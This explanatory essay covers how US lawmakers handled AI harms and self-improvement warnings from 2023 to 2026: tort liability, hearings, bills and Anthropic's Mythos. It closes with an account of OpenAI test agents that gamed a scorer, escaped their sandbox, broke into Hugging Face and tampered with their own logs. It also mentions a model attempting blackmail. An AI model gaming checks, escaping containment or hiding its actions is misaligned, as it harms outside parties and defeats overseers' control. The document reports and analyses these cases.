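# How Legislators Respond to AI Incidents and Claims of Recursive Self-Improvement

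## Background: liability, regulation and self-improving AI

Since 2023, legislatures in the United States and Europe have had to decide how to respond to AI systems that cause harm without being told to, and to claims that AI will soon take over the work of building better AI. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, lawmakers' term for the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies and their customers increasingly run the models as agents, which execute code, use websites and log in to accounts without a person approving each step. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing broke into the AI software company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that days later OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked other companies during tests.

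Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. As the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, regulating it therefore falls largely to tort law, the mostly judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. Some lawmakers want to strengthen those rules, others want a regulator that steps in before anyone gets hurt, and some bills would do both.

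### What Congress can do

At a hearing, a committee takes testimony in public. Witnesses make short statements, submit longer written ones and answer questions. The hearing produces a record and some publicity but binds no one. A bill can advance without a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

An investigation has more force, because a committee can compel evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) sets out the rules. Nearly all House committees let their chairs issue subpoenas alone, while most Senate committees require the consent of the ranking member, who leads the minority party's side. Anyone who refuses to comply with a subpoena risks criminal prosecution for contempt or a civil suit. An investigation must fall within the committee's jurisdiction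 and serve a valid legislative purpose, and it cannot end in a fine or an award of damages. Members who do not chair a committee can't open an official investigation, so their letters to AI companies are requests for voluntary cooperation.

A discussion draft is bill text that a member publishes for comment without formally introducing it. It has no bill number, and no committee has to consider it. It can still reach a committee, though, because the chair may put forward a new draft text in place of a bill already introduced.

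A bill is a proposed law, and any particular bill is unlikely to be enacted. After a member introduces it, it goes to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can handle, so the chair picks the few it will consider. At a session called a markup, committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control which bills get a vote. A simple majority can then pass a bill, although a commonly used fast-track procedure requires two-thirds. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on it, so a contested bill usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators.

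Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. The current Congress ends in January 2027.

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills as they stood on August 3, 2026, lists only one enacted law. This is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. A few other bills had passed one chamber. Most of the rest had only been introduced, which means that a member had filed the text and is weak evidence of whether a bill will ever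 bind a company.

Because tort law is mostly state law, federal bills on AI also raise the question of preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can be total or partial (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). One bill on Steptoe's list, the NO FAKES Act of 2026, would partially preempt state law. It would override state laws on AI replicas of people's voices and faces, but keep the grounds for suing that state law already recognized on January 2, 2025. For a developer, a weak federal rule that overrides strict state ones may be better than no federal rule, so a short preemption clause can matter more than the rest of the bill.

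### Paying afterwards or meeting conditions first

Liability makes someone pay for harm after it happens. Regulation sets conditions beforehand, such as requiring a developer to publish a safety plan, let outsiders test a model, or get a license from the government before release. Liability needs no new agency, and nobody has to work out in advance what safe practice looks like, because a court decides after the harm whether the defendant must pay the victim. Regulation can prevent the harm, but only if someone knows what to require.

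Liability rules vary in strictness. Suppose a developer runs an AI agent to collect shipping prices. The agent finds a flaw in a freight firm's server, uses it to break in, and wrecks the machine. The freight firm has no contract with the developer and has never used its products.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The freight firm would have to prove four things: that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached the duty, that the firm suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. Duty is easy to prove because, according to Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Breach is harder to prove. The firm must show what a careful developer would have done, such as testing the agent for break-ins or limiting its network access,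 and that this developer didn't do it. To prove causation, the firm must show that the damage would not have occurred without the lapse and that damage of this sort was reasonably foreseeable.

Recklessness means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, so a careless oversight is not enough. It is harder to prove because the firm must show what people at the company knew. The firm might be able to prove it with an internal message warning that the agent had attacked servers in earlier tests, followed by a decision to run it anyway.

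Strict liability does not depend on how careful the developer was. The firm would have to prove that it was injured, that the developer's activity caused the injury, and that the activity belongs to a category subject to strict liability. The classic category is "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way.

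Product liability holds commercial sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. The victim must show that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. Lawyers usually class this as strict liability, although Ramakrishnan observes that several of its tests for a defect come close to testing whether the maker was careless. In the shipping example, the claim fails on the first requirement because the developer was running its own agent and sold nothing. If the developer had sold the agent to a shop owner who then used it, the freight firm could bring a claim, but it is unsettled whether software is a product or a service. A federal trial judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot counts as a product.

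Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only one of these standards that clearly applies to AI developers today. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes whether to go further as a core dispute in the current debate. The argument for strict liability is that whoever creates an unusual danger should bear its costs. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a general-purpose model also creates large benefits that its developer never gets paid for, so a company that must pay for every harm may withhold useful things. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. A fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. This is a good argument against holding developers strictly liable for every misuse by a customer, but a much weaker one in the case of the freight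 firm, where the developer's own agent did the damage.

### When nobody intended the act

Most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, as Just Security explains, and the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentional access without authorization. According to an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), these requirements fit AI agents poorly. An agent may exceed its authority simply by pursuing the goal it was given, without malice on anyone's part, although the same act would be a crime if a human did it knowingly.

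According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), no court has said how to measure intent when an AI system breaks into a computer. They think a company that switches off safeguards and leaves a capable model connected to outside networks could face a claim under the statute's reckless-damage provision. That may be right, but the provision also requires that someone intentionally accessed the computer. The closest precedent they cite is a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and government machines without further direction from him. However, he released the program on purpose, unlike a developer whose agent escaped from a test.

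More recently, in August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's AI browser from Amazon's website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court had no precedent to follow and held that, on those facts, the user accesses the site, not the AI tool. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication, adds that the court was only judging whether Amazon was likely to succeed. The reasoning is sensible enough when a shopper sends an agent to buy something, but it offers little help when an agent goes somewhere no user sent it during a company's internal test.

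Civil law also leaves a gap. If the agent in the shipping example entered the freight firm's database repeatedly but broke nothing, the firm could still spend a large sum finding out what happened. The hacking statute lets a victim sue for such a loss only if someone violated the statute, which brings back the problem of intent. Negligence doesn't require intent, but it generally gives no remedy for purely financial loss of this kind. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps remedial black holes. He wants courts to fill them by creating a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the agent's behavior alone, since outsiders rarely know how a developer tested its model.

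One could instead treat the agent like an employee, whose employer must pay for wrongs committed on the job. That could work for deliberate acts such as fraud, but for careless ones a court would have to decide what a reasonable AI would have done, and it is not obvious what to compare the agent with. For example, if nearly all doctors rely on the same diagnostic model, their error rate mostly reflects the model's own errors and can't serve as an independent standard.

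The difficulty also arises in Britain. Its computer misuse statute dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap over whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work of building better AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. In the weak form, AI helps human researchers by writing code, running experiments and checking results, while people choose the direction. In the strong form, AI replaces the researchers, and each system designs its successor. Some companies use the phrase whenever AI contributes to improving models, and others only when the process is fully autonomous, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the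 Los Angeles Times.

In that report, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says the weak form has been going on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, worries about the strong form. He argues that AI works much faster than people do, so progress accelerates as people drop out of the process. Both can be right because they are talking about different forms, but a legislator could easily think they disagree about a fact.

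No agreed line separates the weak form of self-improvement from the strong form. A company can hand over a tenth of its research to AI, then a quarter, then most of it, without crossing a visible threshold. Loose talk blurs the distinction further. Elon Musk said in March 2026 of his company xAI that "every successive model is built by the one before it", then clarified that the process was not yet fully automated. People often cite evidence of the weak form as proof that the strong form has arrived, or dismiss the strong form because the weak one is familiar. People also confuse self-improvement with superintelligence, which is a level of ability at which AI outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Self-improvement is one process that might lead there.

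A law banning AI that contributes to AI research would cover an ordinary programmer's coding assistant, while a ban on AI research with no humans involved might not cover anyone yet, since AI companies still describe people supervising the work. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to this research, which falls outside product liability because it happens inside the companies before they sell anything.

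### Incidents and warnings

An AI incident is an event in which a system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside its developer's control. Axios reported a small one, in which an Australian man's agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full class, bumping someone else. A warning is a claim about the future, such as that strong self-improvement will produce an AI beyond human control.

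Congress may investigate either an AI incident or a warning about self-improving AI. The Supreme Court has held that its power to investigate extends to "proposed or possibly needed statutes", in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, so a committee can act before anyone is harmed. But an incident gives the committee a company to question, records to subpoena and a timeline to establish, and members argue about who is to blame and which rule would have prevented the harm. When they are responding to a warning, members first have to decide which experts to believe.

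Negligence and product liability both require an actual injury, so courts cannot award damages for a catastrophe that hasn't occurred. This pushes legislators who want to act on a warning toward regulation. The size of the feared harm does too, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing ruin might develop AI even faster in the hope of earning enough to survive. He also expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them, at a time when almost nobody else can find them.

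In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed rules might be premature while the science was young and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought the science was still young but the capabilities were arriving, and he called for regulation in advance. His earlier worry still applies, because a regulator who acts on a warning has to write rules for a danger that nobody has seen. The same event can also be both an incident and part of a warning. The Hugging Face breach is an incident when the subject is hacking, but it becomes part of a warning when someone cites it as a sign that people will permanently lose control of AI.

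## The hearings of 2023 to mid-2026: from ChatGPT to superintelligence

Congress held its first prominent hearing on ChatGPT and similar systems in May 2023. Over the next three years, members' main worry shifted from fake voices and lost jobs to competition with China, then to superintelligence, and in the spring of 2026 to hacking. Throughout this period, some members of both parties asked for binding rules, but none of these hearings led to a law on frontier AI.

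### The Senate hearings and the licensing plan

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee did much of the early work. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Between May 2023 and September 2024 it held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". Blumenthal opened the first by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said he kept wondering what would have happened if the software had produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin's leadership, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

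Senators mostly explained their urgency by pointing to social media. Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice with social media and failed to act, leaving children exposed to predators and toxic content. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said it had just approved four bills on the online abuse of children, an issue that had gone almost two decades without attention. He added that the Senate was meant to slow things down, which made it badly suited to fast-changing technology. The comparison was a good argument for speed, but social media had no close parallel to software that breaks into a computer without being told to, and the comparison steered senators toward harms they already knew, such as disinformation and lost privacy.

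Superintelligence came up briefly at the first hearing. Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as having called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Another witness, the New York University professor Gary Marcus, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said the industry could cause significant harm to the world in many ways.

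Altman also suggested that the government require licenses and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and none for the technology itself. Her approach would spare the makers of harmless products a lot of paperwork, but it works poorly for a model that does damage before anyone has put it to use, as in the Hugging Face breach.

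The second hearing, in July 2023, was much more about loss of control. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that all three witnesses thought very dangerous systems might be close. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, talked mainly about biological weapons. His company had studied them for six months and found that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps that require rare expertise, though unreliably. He thought they might fill in all of them in two or three years. Amodei wanted to require new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, but admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage.

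Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, said he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now thought it could arrive within years or decades. He asked for licenses and for research on defending society against rogue AI systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a mandatory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules. Three years later, an AI system did break into other computers, at Hugging Face, and the breach led to a Senate hearing in September 2026.

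By then Blumenthal had decided that Congress should create a new agency. He praised the safety commitments that seven companies had just made at the White House, but called them unspecific and unenforceable. He thought both parties could support licenses for companies doing high-risk development, independent testing, limits on uses involving elections and nuclear weapons, and disclosure when people are dealing with AI. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection from lawsuits that Section 230 gives social media platforms. Hawley was less confident that anything would pass, having seen "absolutely zero movement" on serious legislation about the big technology companies.

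In September 2023 the two senators published a framework built around licensing. Companies developing the most advanced models would register with an independent oversight body, which could refuse or withdraw a license. To decide well, the body would need tests that could tell safe models from dangerous ones, and Amodei had just told the senators that such tests barely existed. At a hearing that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted narrower rules. He dismissed as science fiction the idea of uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.

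The framework was only an outline, and the subcommittee's next two hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. The subcommittee returned to the most advanced models in September 2024. The witnesses included William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, according to a transcript on the news site Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2024).

### How much the industry set the terms

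Critics of these hearings have argued that senators learned to think about AI from the companies they were supposed to oversee. Leach (2026) makes the most detailed version of this argument in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach sorted the witnesses from all six hearings by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines in their testimony and grouped them by recurring theme.

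Three assumptions stood out. The first is that AI will bring vast benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI's systems might one day help cure cancer and slow climate change but couldn't yet do so. Blumenthal later mentioned the same benefits without the caveat. The second is that nobody can stop AI. Dally said the genie was already out of the bottle, Senator Cory Booker used the same image, and Blumenthal said a pause in development was not going to happen. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that carries American values, so holding them back helps China. Leach concludes that together these assumptions make present harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage, seem worth tolerating, and make strong regulation seem futile or unpatriotic.

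The point about lost caveats is convincing, but the claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry is not. Leach counts 21 witnesses, the same number as the study's appendix, but elsewhere writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't match the appendix on any reading. The appendix labels eight people as tech industry only. Three more have mixed labels, including Bengio, who testified as a university professor. Adding the two former OpenAI insiders, Saunders and Toner, brings the total to 13. The industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, and the higher figure includes people who came to criticize their old company.

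The method has limits too. One person chose and grouped the passages, and the study does not report how often each idea appeared or compare senators' views before and after they heard the testimony. It can show that senators and executives shared certain ideas, but not that the senators got them from the executives.

Leach also assumes that AI models copy patterns, never really learn, and will never live up to their promoters' claims. Someone who believes this will tend to take a warning about dangerous AI as another kind of advertising. Leach quotes Russell's estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion as an example of hype. In the hearing, Russell followed that estimate almost at once with Alan Turing's warning that machines would eventually take control, and then asked for the kill switch.

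Similarly, Leach presents Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as nationalism and follows it with an executive's case for a hands-off approach. Klobuchar was arguing that the United States should write guardrails soon so that it would not have to defer to other countries' rules. Leach also says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed development or limited the companies' power, although both had proposed licensing, which could do either. The objection that licenses suit companies rich enough to obtain them would be a stronger argument that the industry had influence than the claim that nobody wanted regulation.

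### China and superintelligence in 2025

Leach's third assumption describes the hearings of 2025 better than those of 2023. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that Altman and three other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race". Two years earlier, Altman had proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, according to Fortune (2025). Two weeks after the Senate hearing, a House subcommittee met to discuss regulation and American leadership. Republicans on the subcommittee attacked Europe's AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Transcript*.

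In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Most of it was about beating China, but several members also asked what would happen if the winner lost control of its AI. According to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the policy newsletter Transformer, members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months before.

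Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip to illustrate a rogue AI army. He said nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. It would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. The goal is common sense, as Krishnamoorthi said, but it would be hard to use as a legal standard because nobody has an agreed test for whether a system shares human values, or even a settled list of those values. Depending on how strict they were, regulators could block every advanced model or accept a company's assurance. The requirement to obey human laws would also raise the problem of intent again.

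Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems. She then asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. If it could, developing advanced AI first offers little protection, and the main argument for racing is much weaker. She had used most of her time on other subjects, so nobody got to answer.

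Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, began the clearest exchange about recursive self-improvement. He said that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development, and asked which line China must not be allowed to cross. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, named automated AI research. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said one would not want a system capable of blackmail to design its successor. He was referring to an experiment in which his company's model, Claude, had tried to blackmail an engineer. Moran had understood the mechanism, but he asked about it as something China must not get first, which did not commit him to supporting a rule against automated research in American companies.

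Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outsiders should have to verify that companies met safety standards. Clark, representing Amodei's company, thought it was too early to say because the government and the companies first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He treated the immaturity of testing as a reason to wait, whereas two years earlier, in 2023, Amodei had called testing immature but still wanted to make it mandatory.

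Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably frightened many of his colleagues. But fear did not lead directly to support for regulation. That week, the Senate was still considering a provision to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years.

Blumenthal and Hawley went further in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to an Energy Department testing program and could not deploy them without complying. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The department would also study the prospect of superintelligence and how the government should respond, including whether to nationalize superintelligent systems.

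The bill relied on an existing agency, the Energy Department, instead of the new one proposed in the 2023 framework. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has scientists and secure facilities, and it can test for dangers that are unwise to discuss in public. A leading AI company might be able to absorb a fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, so the ban on deployment would do more to make companies comply. But the ban would come too late for some of the dangers the study was meant to examine, because a company could use a model to build its successor for months before deploying either one to customers. The bill has not become law.

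### How many members take advanced AI seriously

The members who speak at hearings are not a random sample, so a few striking questions are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole thinks. A survey posted online in January 2026 tried to cover every member. It used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. It then used GPT-4o to score the statements for how seriously the member took AGI, how much the member worried about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drove the member's views. The survey compared these scores with a standard measure of each member's ideology.

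The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, and ideology did not predict who they were. The published list has ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. But they feared different things. The author describes seven as concerned mostly or entirely with losing to China, six of them Republicans. The members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats, although the author concedes that the plot of scores for this worry looks largely like noise.

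The survey is useful as a collection of quotations, which readers can check, but its scores are less trustworthy. The author spot-checked them and found them reasonable, but did not compare them systematically with human judgments. Some classifications rest on little evidence. Tokuda is on the list largely because of her question in June 2025, and Representative Dan Crenshaw because he interviewed a well-known AI pessimist on a podcast in 2023. In the quotation offered for Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, he only calls AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who have never thought about AGI would also say. The method also favors members who talk a lot, because someone who has read widely about AI but said nothing in public counts as having no view. Members' speeches are also weak evidence of how they will vote.

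### Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected customers. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched. Nobody had yet reported a disaster, but the capability legislators were considering now existed.

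Nine days later, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by Rep. Min's office, describes the discussion. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible guardrails.

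Other members brought up pornographic deepfakes, the war in Iran and electricity use. Burlison compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Members were anxious about different things, so it would have been hard to find a coalition among them for any particular law.

Mythos influenced the White House more immediately. Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Vice President JD Vance was alarmed by what he learned and told AI executives in April that everyone needed to work together. The administration, which had talked mainly about beating China and removing obstacles, began considering formal oversight. It also asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more operators of critical infrastructure.

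Concern about Mythos could lead to opposite policies. In May, Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration. A committee aide told Government Executive, in *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), that the demonstration showed federal agencies urgently needed the best American models to find and fix flaws before enemies found them. CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defense, reportedly still lacked full access. On this view, restricting a dangerous model can add to the danger by keeping it from defenders.

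On May 13 a bipartisan group led by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The final letter, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), has 35 signatures, from 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had earlier reported 32. Both Moran and Krishnamoorthi signed. Most of the seven requests concern how to handle large numbers of newly discovered flaws. The members wanted a plan for checking and ranking the reports, help for hospitals and utilities slow to install fixes, and a voluntary scheme to give trusted defenders early access to new models.

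The sixth request, which is broader, calls for a process to detect sudden jumps in what models can do, including in AI research and the development of successor models, because such jumps could leave the government less time to respond. This describes recursive self-improvement in administrative terms. The signers could disagree about whether it would lead to superintelligence and still agree that the government should notice if it was happening. That is a sensible way to act on a disputed warning, because a false alarm would do little harm. But the letter had no legal force. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan* notes that the members requested a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

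President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. Two days later, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the country was lucky that Anthropic had warned the government and given defenders a head start, because another company might have released the model to everyone or sold it to the highest bidder. He described relying on a voluntary system as "crossing our fingers" and asked whether the examination should be mandatory.

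Jack Cable, whose company checks AI-written code for flaws, preferred the voluntary version. He argued that wide access to good models helps defenders more than attackers, and that models anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the best ones. Magaziner replied that large financial institutions had told him Mythos had found thousands of weaknesses they hadn't known about. Magaziner's argument was stronger, because he was talking about a review of about 30 days, which is enough time for a bank to fix its worst flaws. Holding a model back for a year would achieve little if rival models are only months behind.

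Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked who would be responsible under current law if an autonomous system protecting a city's water supply made a mistake that caused a failure. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said he didn't know and was unsure what recourse the residents would have. Ordinary negligence law would probably give some of them a claim, but the panel had no liability specialist to explain it.

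Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded safety organization, told members that Mythos should not have surprised them because its hacking abilities matched forecasts made more than a year earlier. He said it was the third time in three or four years that policymakers had been surprised by something experts expected, after ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. His criticism of Congress is fair, although the experts members heard in 2023 disagreed about what was coming.

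No member at the June hearing asked about superintelligence or AI that builds its successors. The China committee had raised those subjects only a year earlier, but a real model that could break into banks had since displaced them. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, spent much of his opening statement on China, especially the free Chinese models that developers around the world were adopting. *ICYMI* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee majority's summary, mentions American leadership in its headline and includes nothing from Magaziner or Ramirez.

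On June 12, eight days after the hearing, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply, but said the security concern did not justify the order. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that more than 100 security experts asked the government to reverse the order. They said other models could do much of the same work, and called for an open and scientific way of making such decisions. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in late June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that adequate safeguards were in place and let companies and agencies use Mythos again. Without a vote in Congress, the Commerce Department had in effect withdrawn and then granted a license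 for a frontier model. Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted to give that power to an independent body in 2023.

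## The Hugging Face breach and the Senate hearing it led to

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI took a week to find out. Members of Congress from both parties then sent OpenAI long lists of questions, and on September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the breach.

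### What happened in July

The breach happened while OpenAI was testing several of its models on cybersecurity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model, unavailable to the public, caused most of the trouble. Some of the test problems may have been impossible to solve. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the models came to this conclusion themselves, which seems to have pushed them to cheat. They shared tips on an improvised message board, escaped from the test environment onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face.

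According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the exam's answers. OpenAI asked two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), to investigate, and they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce an answer to any problem without properly solving it, and they were looking for a way to trick the scorer into accepting those answers. They also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. This explanation is more worrying than the first because it means the agents attacked another company to get their cheating past a check on their behavior.

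Accounts of the attack give different numbers of agents because they count different groups. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents for the exam. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. News reports of "hundreds" of agents refer to these 700. Another witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, said about a thousand agents took part in the attack, which is probably a loose rounding of either the 700 or the 1,200. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had at first assumed there were only one or two agents.

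About 7% of the agents joined the attack. Agents passed on what they found and others joined in, so one agent's discovery could set off hundreds more. The 7% figure is therefore not the chance that any one agent would decide to hack someone. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, pointed out that none of the agents alerted a human (Casar, 2026).

### How the facts came out

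Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

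OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* summarizes the company's timeline. Agents began using a message board on May 12. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and accessing the internet without permission, but did not understand the significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents quickly set up the board again. Casar adds that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the company let its tests continue both times.

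On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page one. OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents, which might help explain their behavior. It also omitted the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month. Senator Josh Hawley later accused the company of having "redacted many important details". METR and Redwood's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what is noted in the text, but this covers only the material OpenAI let the investigators see.

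The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates their inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13. Most of the material concerned July 7 to 13, which is probably why some accounts describe the period as a single week. The inquiry left out the first six weeks of the message board and everything after July 13, including a reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the figure of 1,200 agents may be too low for the whole episode. METR thanked OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and called this an excellent precedent.

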